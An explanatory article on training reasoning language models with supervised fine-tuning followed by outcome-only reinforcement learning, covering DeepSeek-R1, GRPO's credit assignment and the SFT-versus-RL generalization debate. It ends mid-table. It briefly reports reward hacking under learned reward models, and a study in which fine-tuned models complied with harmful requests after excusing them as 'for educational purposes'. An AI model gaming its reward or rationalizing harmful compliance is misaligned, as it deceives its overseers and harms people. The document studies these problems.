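# Supervised fine-tuning followed by outcome-based reinforcement learning: how it shapes reasoning and what it leaves unsupervised

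## The two training stages and the feedback each one gives

Supervised fine-tuning followed by outcome-based reinforcement learning is a two-stage method for training large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to reason through problems in mathematics, science and programming. In the first stage, the model imitates complete worked solutions from another source. In the second, it makes many attempts at problems on its own, and an automatic check rewards those that end in the right answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the combination famous with its R1 model in January 2025. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) call this two-stage method the dominant way to train today's reasoning models after their initial training on general text.

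### How a language model comes to write out its reasoning

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token it could write next. A sampling procedure draws one of them, the token joins the text, and the computation starts again. The writing stops when the model produces a special end token or runs out of room. If x is the problem and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response y is a product with one factor per token:

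P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, to predict each token from the ones before it. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions often appear in lists. Post-training is everything developers do after this point to make the model useful, including both supervised fine-tuning and outcome-based reinforcement learning.

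A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its answer. The reasoning and answer for one problem together form a trajectory. A step is a self-contained part of a trajectory, such as a deduction, a paragraph or a tool call. If the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, then in a sound trajectory the model counts 50 multiples of 2, 20 multiples of 5 and 10 multiples of both, and computes 100 − 50 − 20 + 10 = 40.

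Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a solution like this one as given and raises the probability of each of its tokens. The quantity it pushes down is −log P(y | x). Because P(y | x) is a product, its logarithm is a sum, with a separate term for every token:

−log P(y | x) = −log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

Supervised fine-tuning corrects the model at each token in the solution that it would have been unlikely to write, so a thousand-token solution can provide up to a thousand corrections.

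In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from rewards for its own responses instead of copying a supplied solution. The model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to what to write next. The policy samples a trajectory, also called a rollout, and a program called a verifier checks the result. The verifier returns a reward r, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a stored one; for code, it runs the program against test cases. Training changes the policy to raise its average reward, which for a prompt x is the sum of P(y | x) × r(x, y) over all possible responses y.

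The reward r depends only on the final answer. Suppose the task is to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The correct answer is 40. A rollout that counts the multiples correctly but doesn't add back the 10 numbers counted twice gets 30 and scores 0. A rollout that wrongly counts 45 multiples of 2 and 15 multiples of 5, and also omits the overlap, gets 100 − 45 − 15 = 40 and scores 1.

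This is an unusual form of RL. In the standard textbook exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent receives a reward at every moment the pole stays up. For language models, Lambert explains, practitioners usually treat the entire response as a single action with a single reward. When that final score is the only measure of quality, the method is outcome-only RL. If an automatic verifier assigns the score, the method is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

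### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without the first stage

DeepSeek released two reasoning models together, and the less polished one shows what the second stage does alone. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it by applying RL directly to the company's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no worked solutions beforehand. A short template required a reasoning process between two markers and then an answer between two more. The team deliberately left out any advice on how to reason. The RL algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares several rollouts of the same problem with one another.

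The field's most quoted test was AIME 2024, the 2024 problems from a hard American school mathematics competition with numerical answers. In the first version of the paper, R1-Zero's pass@1, the average share of problems that a single sampled attempt gets right, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Majority voting over 64 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to revisit earlier steps and try alternative approaches, though DeepSeek had not asked it to do either.

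Each attempt returned little information for its length. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2026, reports that each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, and that for most of the run a rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long. One update could therefore use nearly 17 million tokens of reasoning but only 512 grades, one for each final answer. Guo and colleagues think the training still worked partly because the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible candidate solutions for RL to pick out.

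However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single trajectory. DeepSeek suspected that the mixing came from the base model's training data, which was mostly Chinese and English. The reward did not discourage it, because an answer checker returns the same score whatever language the reasoning is in. R1-Zero also did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, among other tasks, because its training had covered only reasoning tasks.

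### The four stages of DeepSeek-R1

With R1, DeepSeek tried to keep the reasoning but make the output less messy. The training pipeline has two rounds, each consisting of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek-R1's training opens with SFT on thousands of long solutions, which DeepSeek called a cold start. (Lambert puts the number above 100,000, but DeepSeek reports thousands in both versions of its paper.) To get these solutions, the team prompted models with a long worked example or asked them directly for answers with reflection and checking. It also collected R1-Zero's outputs in a readable format and had human annotators tidy the results. Each solution ended with a summary for the reader.

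DeepSeek next applied RL with rule-based rewards, much as it had for R1-Zero, until performance on reasoning tasks levelled off. It then used the resulting model to generate new SFT data. The team sampled several responses to each problem, kept only the correct ones, and removed reasoning that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which the team added roughly 200,000 on other tasks, such as writing, factual questions and translation. The team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base afresh on the combined data, so the new model learned from the RL-trained model by imitating its responses.

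Solutions were selected for the new dataset because they had a correct final answer and tidy presentation. SFT then raised the probability of every token in them, including the tokens of any bad step that didn't make the answer wrong. The rollout with 45 and 15 in it, for example, would have been selected. SFT can therefore give feedback on every token of a solution whose individual steps were never checked.

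A final round of RL mixed reasoning problems with general requests. Rules still scored the reasoning problems, while learned reward models scored the general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. Learned reward models are easier to game than rules. Guo and colleagues found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure, so they used the reward models only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

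The revised paper gives scores for the model at each point. IF-Eval, in the last column, tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Model | Training that produced it | AIME 2024 (%) | IF-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model, no cold start | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| R1, after stage 1 | SFT on the cold-start solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| R1, after stage 2 | RL with rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 72.0 |
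| R1, after stage 3 | SFT on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1, final | RL on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero's AIME score of 77.9 here replaces the 71.0 reported in the paper's first version, from January 2025. In that version, the finished R1 led R1-Zero by almost nine points on AIME, and the paper credited carefully designed cold-start data with better performance. In the revised figures, the lead is under two points, and R1-Zero scores higher than R1 on a Chinese olympiad set (88.1 against 78.8) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8 against 71.5). R1's extra training stages seem to have made its reasoning readable and the model more useful as a general assistant, without improving its mathematics much. DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what a model explores,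 and these results are at least compatible with that.

### How far "outcome-only" is an idealisation

Even for R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required markers, and gave this the same weight as accuracy. For R1 it added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning more readable. In the last stage, the harmlessness model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scored only the final summary.

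Parts of the reward therefore depended on the body of the trajectory, but none depended on whether a given deduction was correct. A trajectory in flawless English with its markers in place lost nothing on either of the two added terms if it had a wrong count in the middle. The reward can fairly be called "outcome-only" in the narrower sense that the outcome was the only evidence about the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek also considered models that score individual steps but decided against them, partly because it feared reward hacking.

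### The recipe in 2026

The two stages are still in use, though the second has split into many. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that Amazon built on an open base model of 106 billion parameters. It has eight consecutive steps: SFT, then separate rounds of RL for reasoning, coding, instruction-following, general tool use, coding agents and search agents, and finally RL on human-style preferences. The RL rounds are ordered roughly from the hardest reward to game to the easiest. Reasoning and coding come first because their rewards are binary and checked by a program.

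Since R1, the balance between the stages has shifted toward SFT. DeepSeek's cold start used thousands of examples, while Rufus-Air's SFT used 9.01 million, with 27 billion tokens contributing to the training loss. Other models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote many of those solutions, so the "expert" in the first stage is often a model that has itself been trained with RL. Chang and colleagues insist that SFT is "not merely a warm-up", and their scores support this. The model scored 90.8% on AIME 2025 before any RL. After reasoning RL, it scored 88.0%, a drop within the noise of repeated runs, while its GPQA score rose from 68.2% to 73.5%. They also say that SFT helps the later stages by producing enough early successes for sparse rewards to reinforce. A policy that never reaches a right answer gets a reward of 0 every time, which leaves RL with no success to reinforce.

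*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model, from the American company Zyphra, trained in a similar sequence. SFT used 660 billion tokens, about three-quarters of them from long reasoning traces, and four stages of RL followed. The first three used puzzles, mathematics, code and a set of 400 automatically checkable environments. The last tuned chat and instruction-following. Most task rewards were again 0 or 1, but the team added a bonus for shorter correct answers, scaled by how often the model solved the problem. Rufus-Air's reasoning stage also favors shorter responses, through a length penalty. Every phase of ZAYA1's pretraining included long reasoning traces, so the model began imitating worked solutions before SFT.

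*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, gives the most explicit account of what each stage contributes. According to the report, pretraining exposes a model to individual logical steps scattered across many documents. SFT then trains it on complete, successful trajectories, and RL teaches it to recombine the steps, perhaps into paths that no training document contained. This is a design rationale, which the finished model's benchmark scores cannot confirm. Upstage's training also goes beyond SFT and outcome-based RL. Its reasoning RL combines correctness rewards with what it calls process-based evaluation, and its coding rewards cover style and efficiency as well as execution. A separate phase then tunes the model on human preferences.

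Several of the largest open models are trained differently after SFT. Their developers train separate specialists with a great deal of RL, then merge them into one model by on-policy distillation, in which teacher models score the tokens that a student model writes. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among these models. Their pipelines still use SFT and RL to train the teachers.

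### Whose steps, and how often

The stages differ in two independent ways. The first is who wrote the text the model trains on. Training is on-policy if the current model wrote it and off-policy if it came from another source. The second is how much of the text gets its own feedback, which may be every token or only the end.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates both stages with chess. Off-policy imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are instructive but are made in positions a novice will rarely reach. Outcome-only RL is like playing game after game without a coach. The novice plays from their own positions but learns only the result, so they can't tell which move caused a loss. In the Lab's arithmetic example, a student model wrongly answers 21. RL makes that rollout less likely but doesn't indicate whether the error was in the order of operations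 or in the arithmetic.

SFT's feedback is dense in a limited sense. Each token has a target, taken from the solution's author, but the model's own attempt at the problem is never evaluated. If the model tends to forget the overlap between multiples of 2 and multiples of 5, a correct solution shows it what to write in the author's context, but doesn't identify the step missing from its own work. Outcome-only RL does evaluate the model's own work, but it gives the whole attempt a single reward of 0, which doesn't identify the missing step either.

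The two properties give four combinations. The top right cell, where solutions the model didn't write are judged only by their final answers, is mostly data preparation, in which developers keep the solutions with correct answers and then train the model on them by SFT. Neither stage covers the bottom left cell, where the model would get feedback on each step of its own solutions.

| | Feedback at every step | Feedback only at the end |
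|---|---|---|
| **Someone else's trajectories (off-policy)** | Supervised fine-tuning | Sorting borrowed solutions by their final answers |
| **The model's own trajectories (on-policy)** | Empty in the two-stage recipe: feedback on the model's own steps | Outcome-only RL |

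## What supervised fine-tuning on complete solutions teaches

The loss in supervised fine-tuning is the negative sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the example solution's tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

### What the loss does at one token

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient update raises the score of the example's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability.

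Take the counting problem again, with an example solution that contains the line 100 − 50 − 20 + 10 = 40. Suppose that after "20" the model gives "=" a probability of 0.6, because it tends to leave out the overlap, and gives "+" only 0.3. The update pushes "+" up by 0.7 and "=" down by 0.6, which is the right correction. But suppose the solution also opens with "Okay", which the model gave a probability of 0.05 because it normally opens with "First". The update pushes "Okay" up by 0.95, more than it pushes "+", even though "Okay" is only a matter of style and "+" determines the answer.

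Every token has the same weight in the loss, whether it carries the argument or is filler, and the size of its push on the model depends only on how low a probability the model gave it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues, gives a more general form of the loss, with an adjustable weight on each token's term. Plain SFT sets all the weights to 1. Researchers have tried many other settings, some of them nearly opposite. One method trains only on the tokens with the highest loss, and another only on tokens to which the model already gives a high probability. According to the survey, a low probability can mark either a hard step or noise, and the probability alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

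The same update can also be read as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is as if the model sampled its own responses and received a reward only when one matched the example exactly. That reward is 1/P(y | x), so it is largest for the examples the model is least likely to produce. A correct solution in different words would get a reward of 0.

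### Errors that compound

SFT trains a model to continue an expert's text, but when the model solves a problem, it has to continue its own. If it mistakenly writes that there are 45 multiples of 2 from 1 to 100, it must continue from a line that may not appear in any of its training examples, because a competent author wouldn't have written it.

This problem is older than chatbots. In imitation learning, the study of learning to act from demonstrations, the method of copying the expert's choice at each step goes by the name of behavior cloning. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on its errors that grows with the square of the length of the task. Let J be the expected total cost of a task with T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice, averaged over the situations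 the expert gets into. Then, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate the theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*,

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T arises because each step is another chance to go wrong, and the other because a learner that has gone wrong may not recover before the end. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short informal derivation. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the learner never recovers, it loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Multiplying the probability by the number of lost steps and summing over t gives the expected loss.

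Here is the sum for a learner that errs once in a thousand steps (ε = 0.001):

| Steps in the task (T) | Expected bad steps if the learner recovers at once | Expected bad steps if it never recovers | Upper limit T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 almost quadruples the number of bad steps for the learner that never recovers from a mistake. At 1,000 steps, the limit allows every step to be bad, so it no longer restricts anything.

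Ross and colleagues point out that quadratic growth occurs on some problems, so the bound can't be improved in general. For reasoning, though, much depends on whether a model can recover from a mistake, which is the difference between the two middle columns. A model that recounts the multiples of 2 and finds 50 has recovered. Unlike polished solutions, solutions with false starts and corrections contain examples of recovery. Yu and colleagues cite experiments in which models that imitated only the shortest correct solutions did not learn to backtrack, while models trained with RLVR did. They also cite work suggesting that models learn to check and correct themselves better when the wrong steps are left in the examples.

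Later theory is kinder to imitation. Rajaraman and colleagues had proved that the T² is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that may question the expert as it goes along. But in their setting the learner can't carry anything over from one situation to another. A language model uses the same parameters at every position, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this matters a lot. They studied behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss in SFT. For an expert that always makes the same choice in the same situation, they proved that the learner's shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

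R × log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of policies the learner could represent, and R the largest possible total reward. T has dropped out. If the only reward is 0 or 1 for the final answer, then R is 1, and a long solution need not be harder to imitate than a short one. There is a catch in the assumptions: the expert's policy has to be among those the learner can represent. That is doubtful when a small model copies a much larger one, which is how developers often use SFT.

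### Copying R1 against practising alone

*DeepSeek-R1* contains the best-known comparison of SFT and RL on the same base model. DeepSeek trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba. It trained one only with SFT, on the roughly 800,000 samples it had put together for R1 itself. Training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs in this way is called distillation. It trained the other version only with RL, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems.

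The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, and the RL model scored 47.0%. The distilled model also scored higher on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (57.2% against 40.2%), on GPQA Diamond (62.1% against 55.0%) and, narrowly, on MATH-500, an easier mathematics set (94.3% against 91.6%). With a majority vote over 64 attempts, the RL model reached 60.0% on AIME, still less than the distilled model scored with one attempt.

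So for a model of this size, fine-tuning on good solutions worked better than a long RL run with DeepSeek's recipe. But the solutions came from R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that had itself been trained with RL, so the experiment compares RL on a small model with distilling the results of RL on a large one. It doesn't show that SFT is better than RL in general. DeepSeek calls distillation economical, which is true for anyone who already has the teacher model. The experiment also included only one RL run on one base model, and it didn't test SFT on human solutions.

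Developers can also combine distillation with RL. DeepSeek found that applying RL to the distilled models brought significant further gains, though it published no scores for the resulting models. The distilled student still scored below its teacher, which reached 79.8% on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more RL.

### Structure and content

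The 32B model might have learned mathematics from R1's solutions. It might also have learned a way of working, which is to write at length, try things, go back and check, or it might have learned only to imitate how that kind of work sounds.

In some experiments, the content of the solutions seemed to matter surprisingly little. In one that Yu and colleagues cite, disrupting the structure of the example solutions did more harm than corrupting their content. In another, SFT on just 10 examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. These results suggest that the base model could already do much of the reasoning and that SFT mostly got it to write in the right format.

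Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suggest that more than format carries over. They trained the base model Qwen3-14B on several sets of about 20,000 examples. Three sets used the same mathematics problems with different kinds of solution. A fourth used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target, which takes a lot of trial and error but almost no mathematical knowledge.

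| Training examples | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 |
| Mathematics, with long reasoning by a larger model | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 |
| Mathematics, with only that model's final write-up | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 |
| Mathematics, with short human solutions | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 |
| Countdown, with long reasoning by a larger model | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 |

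Training on examples from a number game raised AIME scores a little over half as much as training on the long mathematics solutions. It also worked far better than training on tidy write-ups of real mathematics problems, which had the right content but left out the search for a solution. The human solutions, which often skipped steps, made the model considerably worse at coding.

The model seems to have learned a procedure of trying, backing up and checking. This is "form" in the sense that it involves no particular fact, but it is also a large part of how anyone solves a hard problem. The procedure still depends on the model's existing ability. When Ren and colleagues gave the Countdown examples to InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker reasoner, its AIME score went from 1.7% to 2.3%. Content also matters somewhat, since the long mathematics solutions beat Countdown everywhere in the table.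 Yu and colleagues also cite evidence that developers get better results if they select examples for relevant, coherent steps as well as a correct final answer.

The habit of persisting can carry over to harmful requests. After SFT on the long mathematics solutions, the models in Ren and colleagues' study complied with such requests much more often. They began with a warning, justified answering with a phrase such as "for educational purposes", and then answered. A rule-based detector found this kind of rationalizing in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after SFT on the final solutions alone and 6.3% for the base model. The two training sets had identical problems and final solutions, so the difference comes from the long reasoning.

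### Students that cannot follow their teacher

Small models seem most at risk of learning to imitate reasoning without learning to reason. Ren and colleagues gave the same long mathematics solutions to four Qwen3 base models, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The largest improved broadly, but the smallest gained little or got worse on every benchmark, including mathematics. It copied the length of its teacher's solutions and kept writing very long responses until the end of training.

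Model size may not impose a fixed limit here. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still reached 28.9% on AIME, compared with 55.5% for the 7-billion version and 69.7% for the 14-billion one. However, the smallest model was trained on 40 times as many examples as Ren and colleagues' student models and started from a base model specialized in mathematics.

A stronger teacher isn't always a better one. According to Yu and colleagues, teachers who reason fairly directly can be more useful than teachers whose solutions branch widely, and small models do better when the mix includes some short solutions or some from smaller teachers. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two teachers for the base model Qwen2.5-7B, the stronger Qwen3-14B and a copy of Qwen2.5-7B after RL. Both improved the student's mathematics about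 as much as RL did. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, the student did better after learning from the RL-trained copy than from Qwen3-14B. This fits the worry about Foster and colleagues' assumption, because a model can more easily represent the policy of a close relative than that of a much larger, less closely related model.

### The dispute over memorization

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case against SFT in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama vision-language model on two tasks, then tested it under new rules, which were stated in the prompt. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

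On the text version of the card game, SFT lowered accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15.0%. On text navigation, SFT lowered the accuracy of individual moves from 80.8% to 1.3%, while RL raised it to 91.8%. However, the RL runs all started from a model that had already had some SFT, which the team needed to stabilize the format of its answers.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* by Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) offers an explanation for the collapse. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. After SFT on bare answers, the models failed completely at Sokoban when the prompt renamed the moves, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4. So the team built a fake test, in which the prompt gave the new names but the grader accepted only the old ones. The Llama model scored 90% on it, about the same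 as on ordinary puzzles. It could still play Sokoban. It was ignoring the sentence about names, because that sentence had never changed during training. (The explanation fits three of the four pairings of model and task. Qwen on the card game scored only 1% on the fake test.)

Varying the names during training fixed the problem in Sokoban, but it barely helped on Chu and colleagues' own card test, where face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. Qwen's score on that test rose from 6% to 7%. Adding written-out reasoning to the examples raised it to 89%, compared with 80% for RL. SFT with varied prompts and reasoning matched or beat RL on nearly all the tests. However, the RL baseline was sometimes weak. The Llama model solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL. The example solutions also came from another model that the team had first trained with RL on the same tasks.

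Ren and colleagues think that other researchers stopped training too early. After one pass through their mathematics examples, they too saw weak transfer to other subjects. Over eight passes, scores outside mathematics often dipped and then rose above the base model's. Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the number of updates held at 640, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Overtraining did cause a broad decline, but only after 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate. The pattern isn't universal, since Yu and colleagues cite a study in which performance on unfamiliar tasks first rose and then fell. The best checkpoint for starting RL may also come earlier than the best one for use without further training.

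In the newest reply, from November 2026, Hou and colleagues point out that comparisons often give RL several rollouts per problem and SFT only one solution. In their own setup, RL on mathematics, with eight rollouts per problem, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on 12 general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT nearly matched RL when given as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, and matched it when they added some 98,000 rollouts with wrong answers to equal RL's total. They suspect that these rollouts helped because many of the steps in them were sound. SFT scored higher than RL when 90% of its examples came from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

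That result weakens the slogan, but it doesn't show that RL is unnecessary, because most of the winning examples came from a model already trained with RL. It suggests that much of RL's advantage lies in the solutions the trained model produces, and that SFT on enough of those solutions can pass the advantage on to another model. The averages these studies use to measure generalization probably depend in part on whether a model still answers in the expected format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, one of the SFT models in the single-solution experiments scored 1.1%, far below chance. A model can only score that low if the grader often fails to find a usable answer in its response.

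## How outcome-only reinforcement learning spreads one reward over a whole trajectory

In outcome-only RL, the training algorithm has to turn a single reward of 0 or 1 into a change in the probability of each token. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, does this by giving every token in the trajectory the same credit.

### GRPO step by step

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper replacement for PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), then the usual RL algorithm for language models. PPO trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the value at each token. The value is the expected final reward from that point on, so with a 0/1 reward it is the chance of ending with a correct answer. The value model takes up a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. GRPO drops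 the value model and compares rollouts of the same problem with one another:

1. The policy samples a group of G rollouts of one problem.
2. A verifier checks the final answers, which gives the rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).
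4. Every token in rollout i gets the same advantage, Aᵢ.
5. The update makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those of rollouts with negative advantages less likely.

The quantity that step 5 pushes up is the average, over the G rollouts, of

(1/Lᵢ) × Σₜ min(wᵢₜ × Aᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × KL

Here Lᵢ is the number of tokens in rollout i, and the sum runs over those tokens. The ratio wᵢₜ is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band around 1, which limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the policy. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model after SFT, and β sets how strongly that distance is penalized.

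DeepSeekMath used each batch of rollouts for a single update, so the ratio was 1 when it computed the gradient, and clipping had no effect. Apart from the KL penalty, the update is the SFT update applied to the model's own tokens and multiplied by Aᵢ, which reverses the update's direction when it is negative.

The run used about 144,000 questions, with 64 rollouts for each. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The rewards came from a learned reward model, whereas R1's reasoning problems used rule-based rewards.

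### Eight rollouts, two of them correct

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem and two end in the right answer. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.

| Rollouts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

In the counting problem, one of the two correct rollouts might be the sound solution and the other the one with the wrong counts of 45 and 15. Every token in both gets +1.73. One of the six wrong rollouts might count 50 and 20 correctly but forget to add back the overlap of 10. Its correct counts get −0.58, the same as its faulty last line.

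Two details of the formula affect how much a token's probability changes. One is the factor 1/Lᵢ, which reduces the penalty per token in longer wrong rollouts. Each token in a wrong rollout of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty that a token in a wrong rollout of 1,000 tokens gets.

The other is the division by the standard deviation, which gives the rarer result in a group the larger advantage. With one success in eight, that success gets +2.65. With seven in eight, each success gets only +0.38, and the lone failure gets −2.65. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from Davis and Recht's *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) that GRPO maximizes an arcsine transformation of the expected reward instead of the expected reward itself. For a problem with success rate p and a very large group, this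 is 2 arcsin √p. Its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. GRPO therefore puts extra weight on the easiest and hardest problems, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, maximizes p itself. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every problem.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can make models overconfident when outcomes are partly random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models trained with standard GRPO to predict the probabilities of chance events became extremely overconfident, while models trained without the division were well calibrated.

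### Groups that are all right or all wrong

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0, so the formula becomes 0/0. Standard implementations then set every advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Only the KL penalty is left, and it pulls the policy back toward the reference model regardless of the answers.

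If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts has a (1 − p)^G chance of containing no success. With eight rollouts, that chance is 10% at p = 0.25 but 92% at p = 0.01. Even with 64 rollouts, it is still 53% at p = 0.01. A problem that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts may be the kind it can learn most from, but most of the computation used on it is wasted.

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that more than 80% of rollout groups contained no correct answer at the start of training on a curated set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. They chose hard problems, mostly ones that a model had failed in all of 64 or 128 attempts, so the figure describes the edge of a model's ability and not an ordinary training run. In *P^2O* (2026), which also concentrates on hard problems, all six rollouts were wrong for 28.2% of the hard problems collected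 during one pass through the data.

One remedy is dynamic sampling, in which developers run more problems than they need and discard the groups whose rollouts all received the same reward. The policy still has to generate the discarded rollouts in full, so *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) instead predicts each problem's difficulty beforehand and skips those that look too easy or too hard. Both methods fill more of the batch with groups whose rewards differ, but the model learns nothing from the problems it never solves.

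The groups that survive this filter also give biased advantage estimates for hard problems. At a true success rate of 1%, a correct rollout would have a normalized advantage of √(0.99/0.01), or about 9.9. But a group of eight with at least one correct rollout has a measured success rate of at least 1/8, so a correct rollout's advantage is at most about 2.65. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that this underestimate is systematic for correct answers to hard problems, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove it.

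### What each step deserves

Value is the chance of ending with a correct answer, so a natural measure of a step is how much it changes that chance. The step's true advantage is the value after the step minus the value before it.

Consider a failed attempt at the counting problem that has three steps. The model solves this problem a quarter of the time, so the value, which is its chance of success, starts at 0.25. In the first step, the model counts 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5. It nearly always gets this far, so the value stays at 0.25. In the second step, it notices that 10 numbers are multiples of both, and the value rises to 0.75. In the third, it subtracts the 10 instead of adding it, computes 100 − 50 − 20 − 10 = 20, and answers 20, so the value falls to 0.

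| Step | Value before | Value after | True advantage | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts 50 and 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Notices the overlap of 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| Subtracts the 10 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

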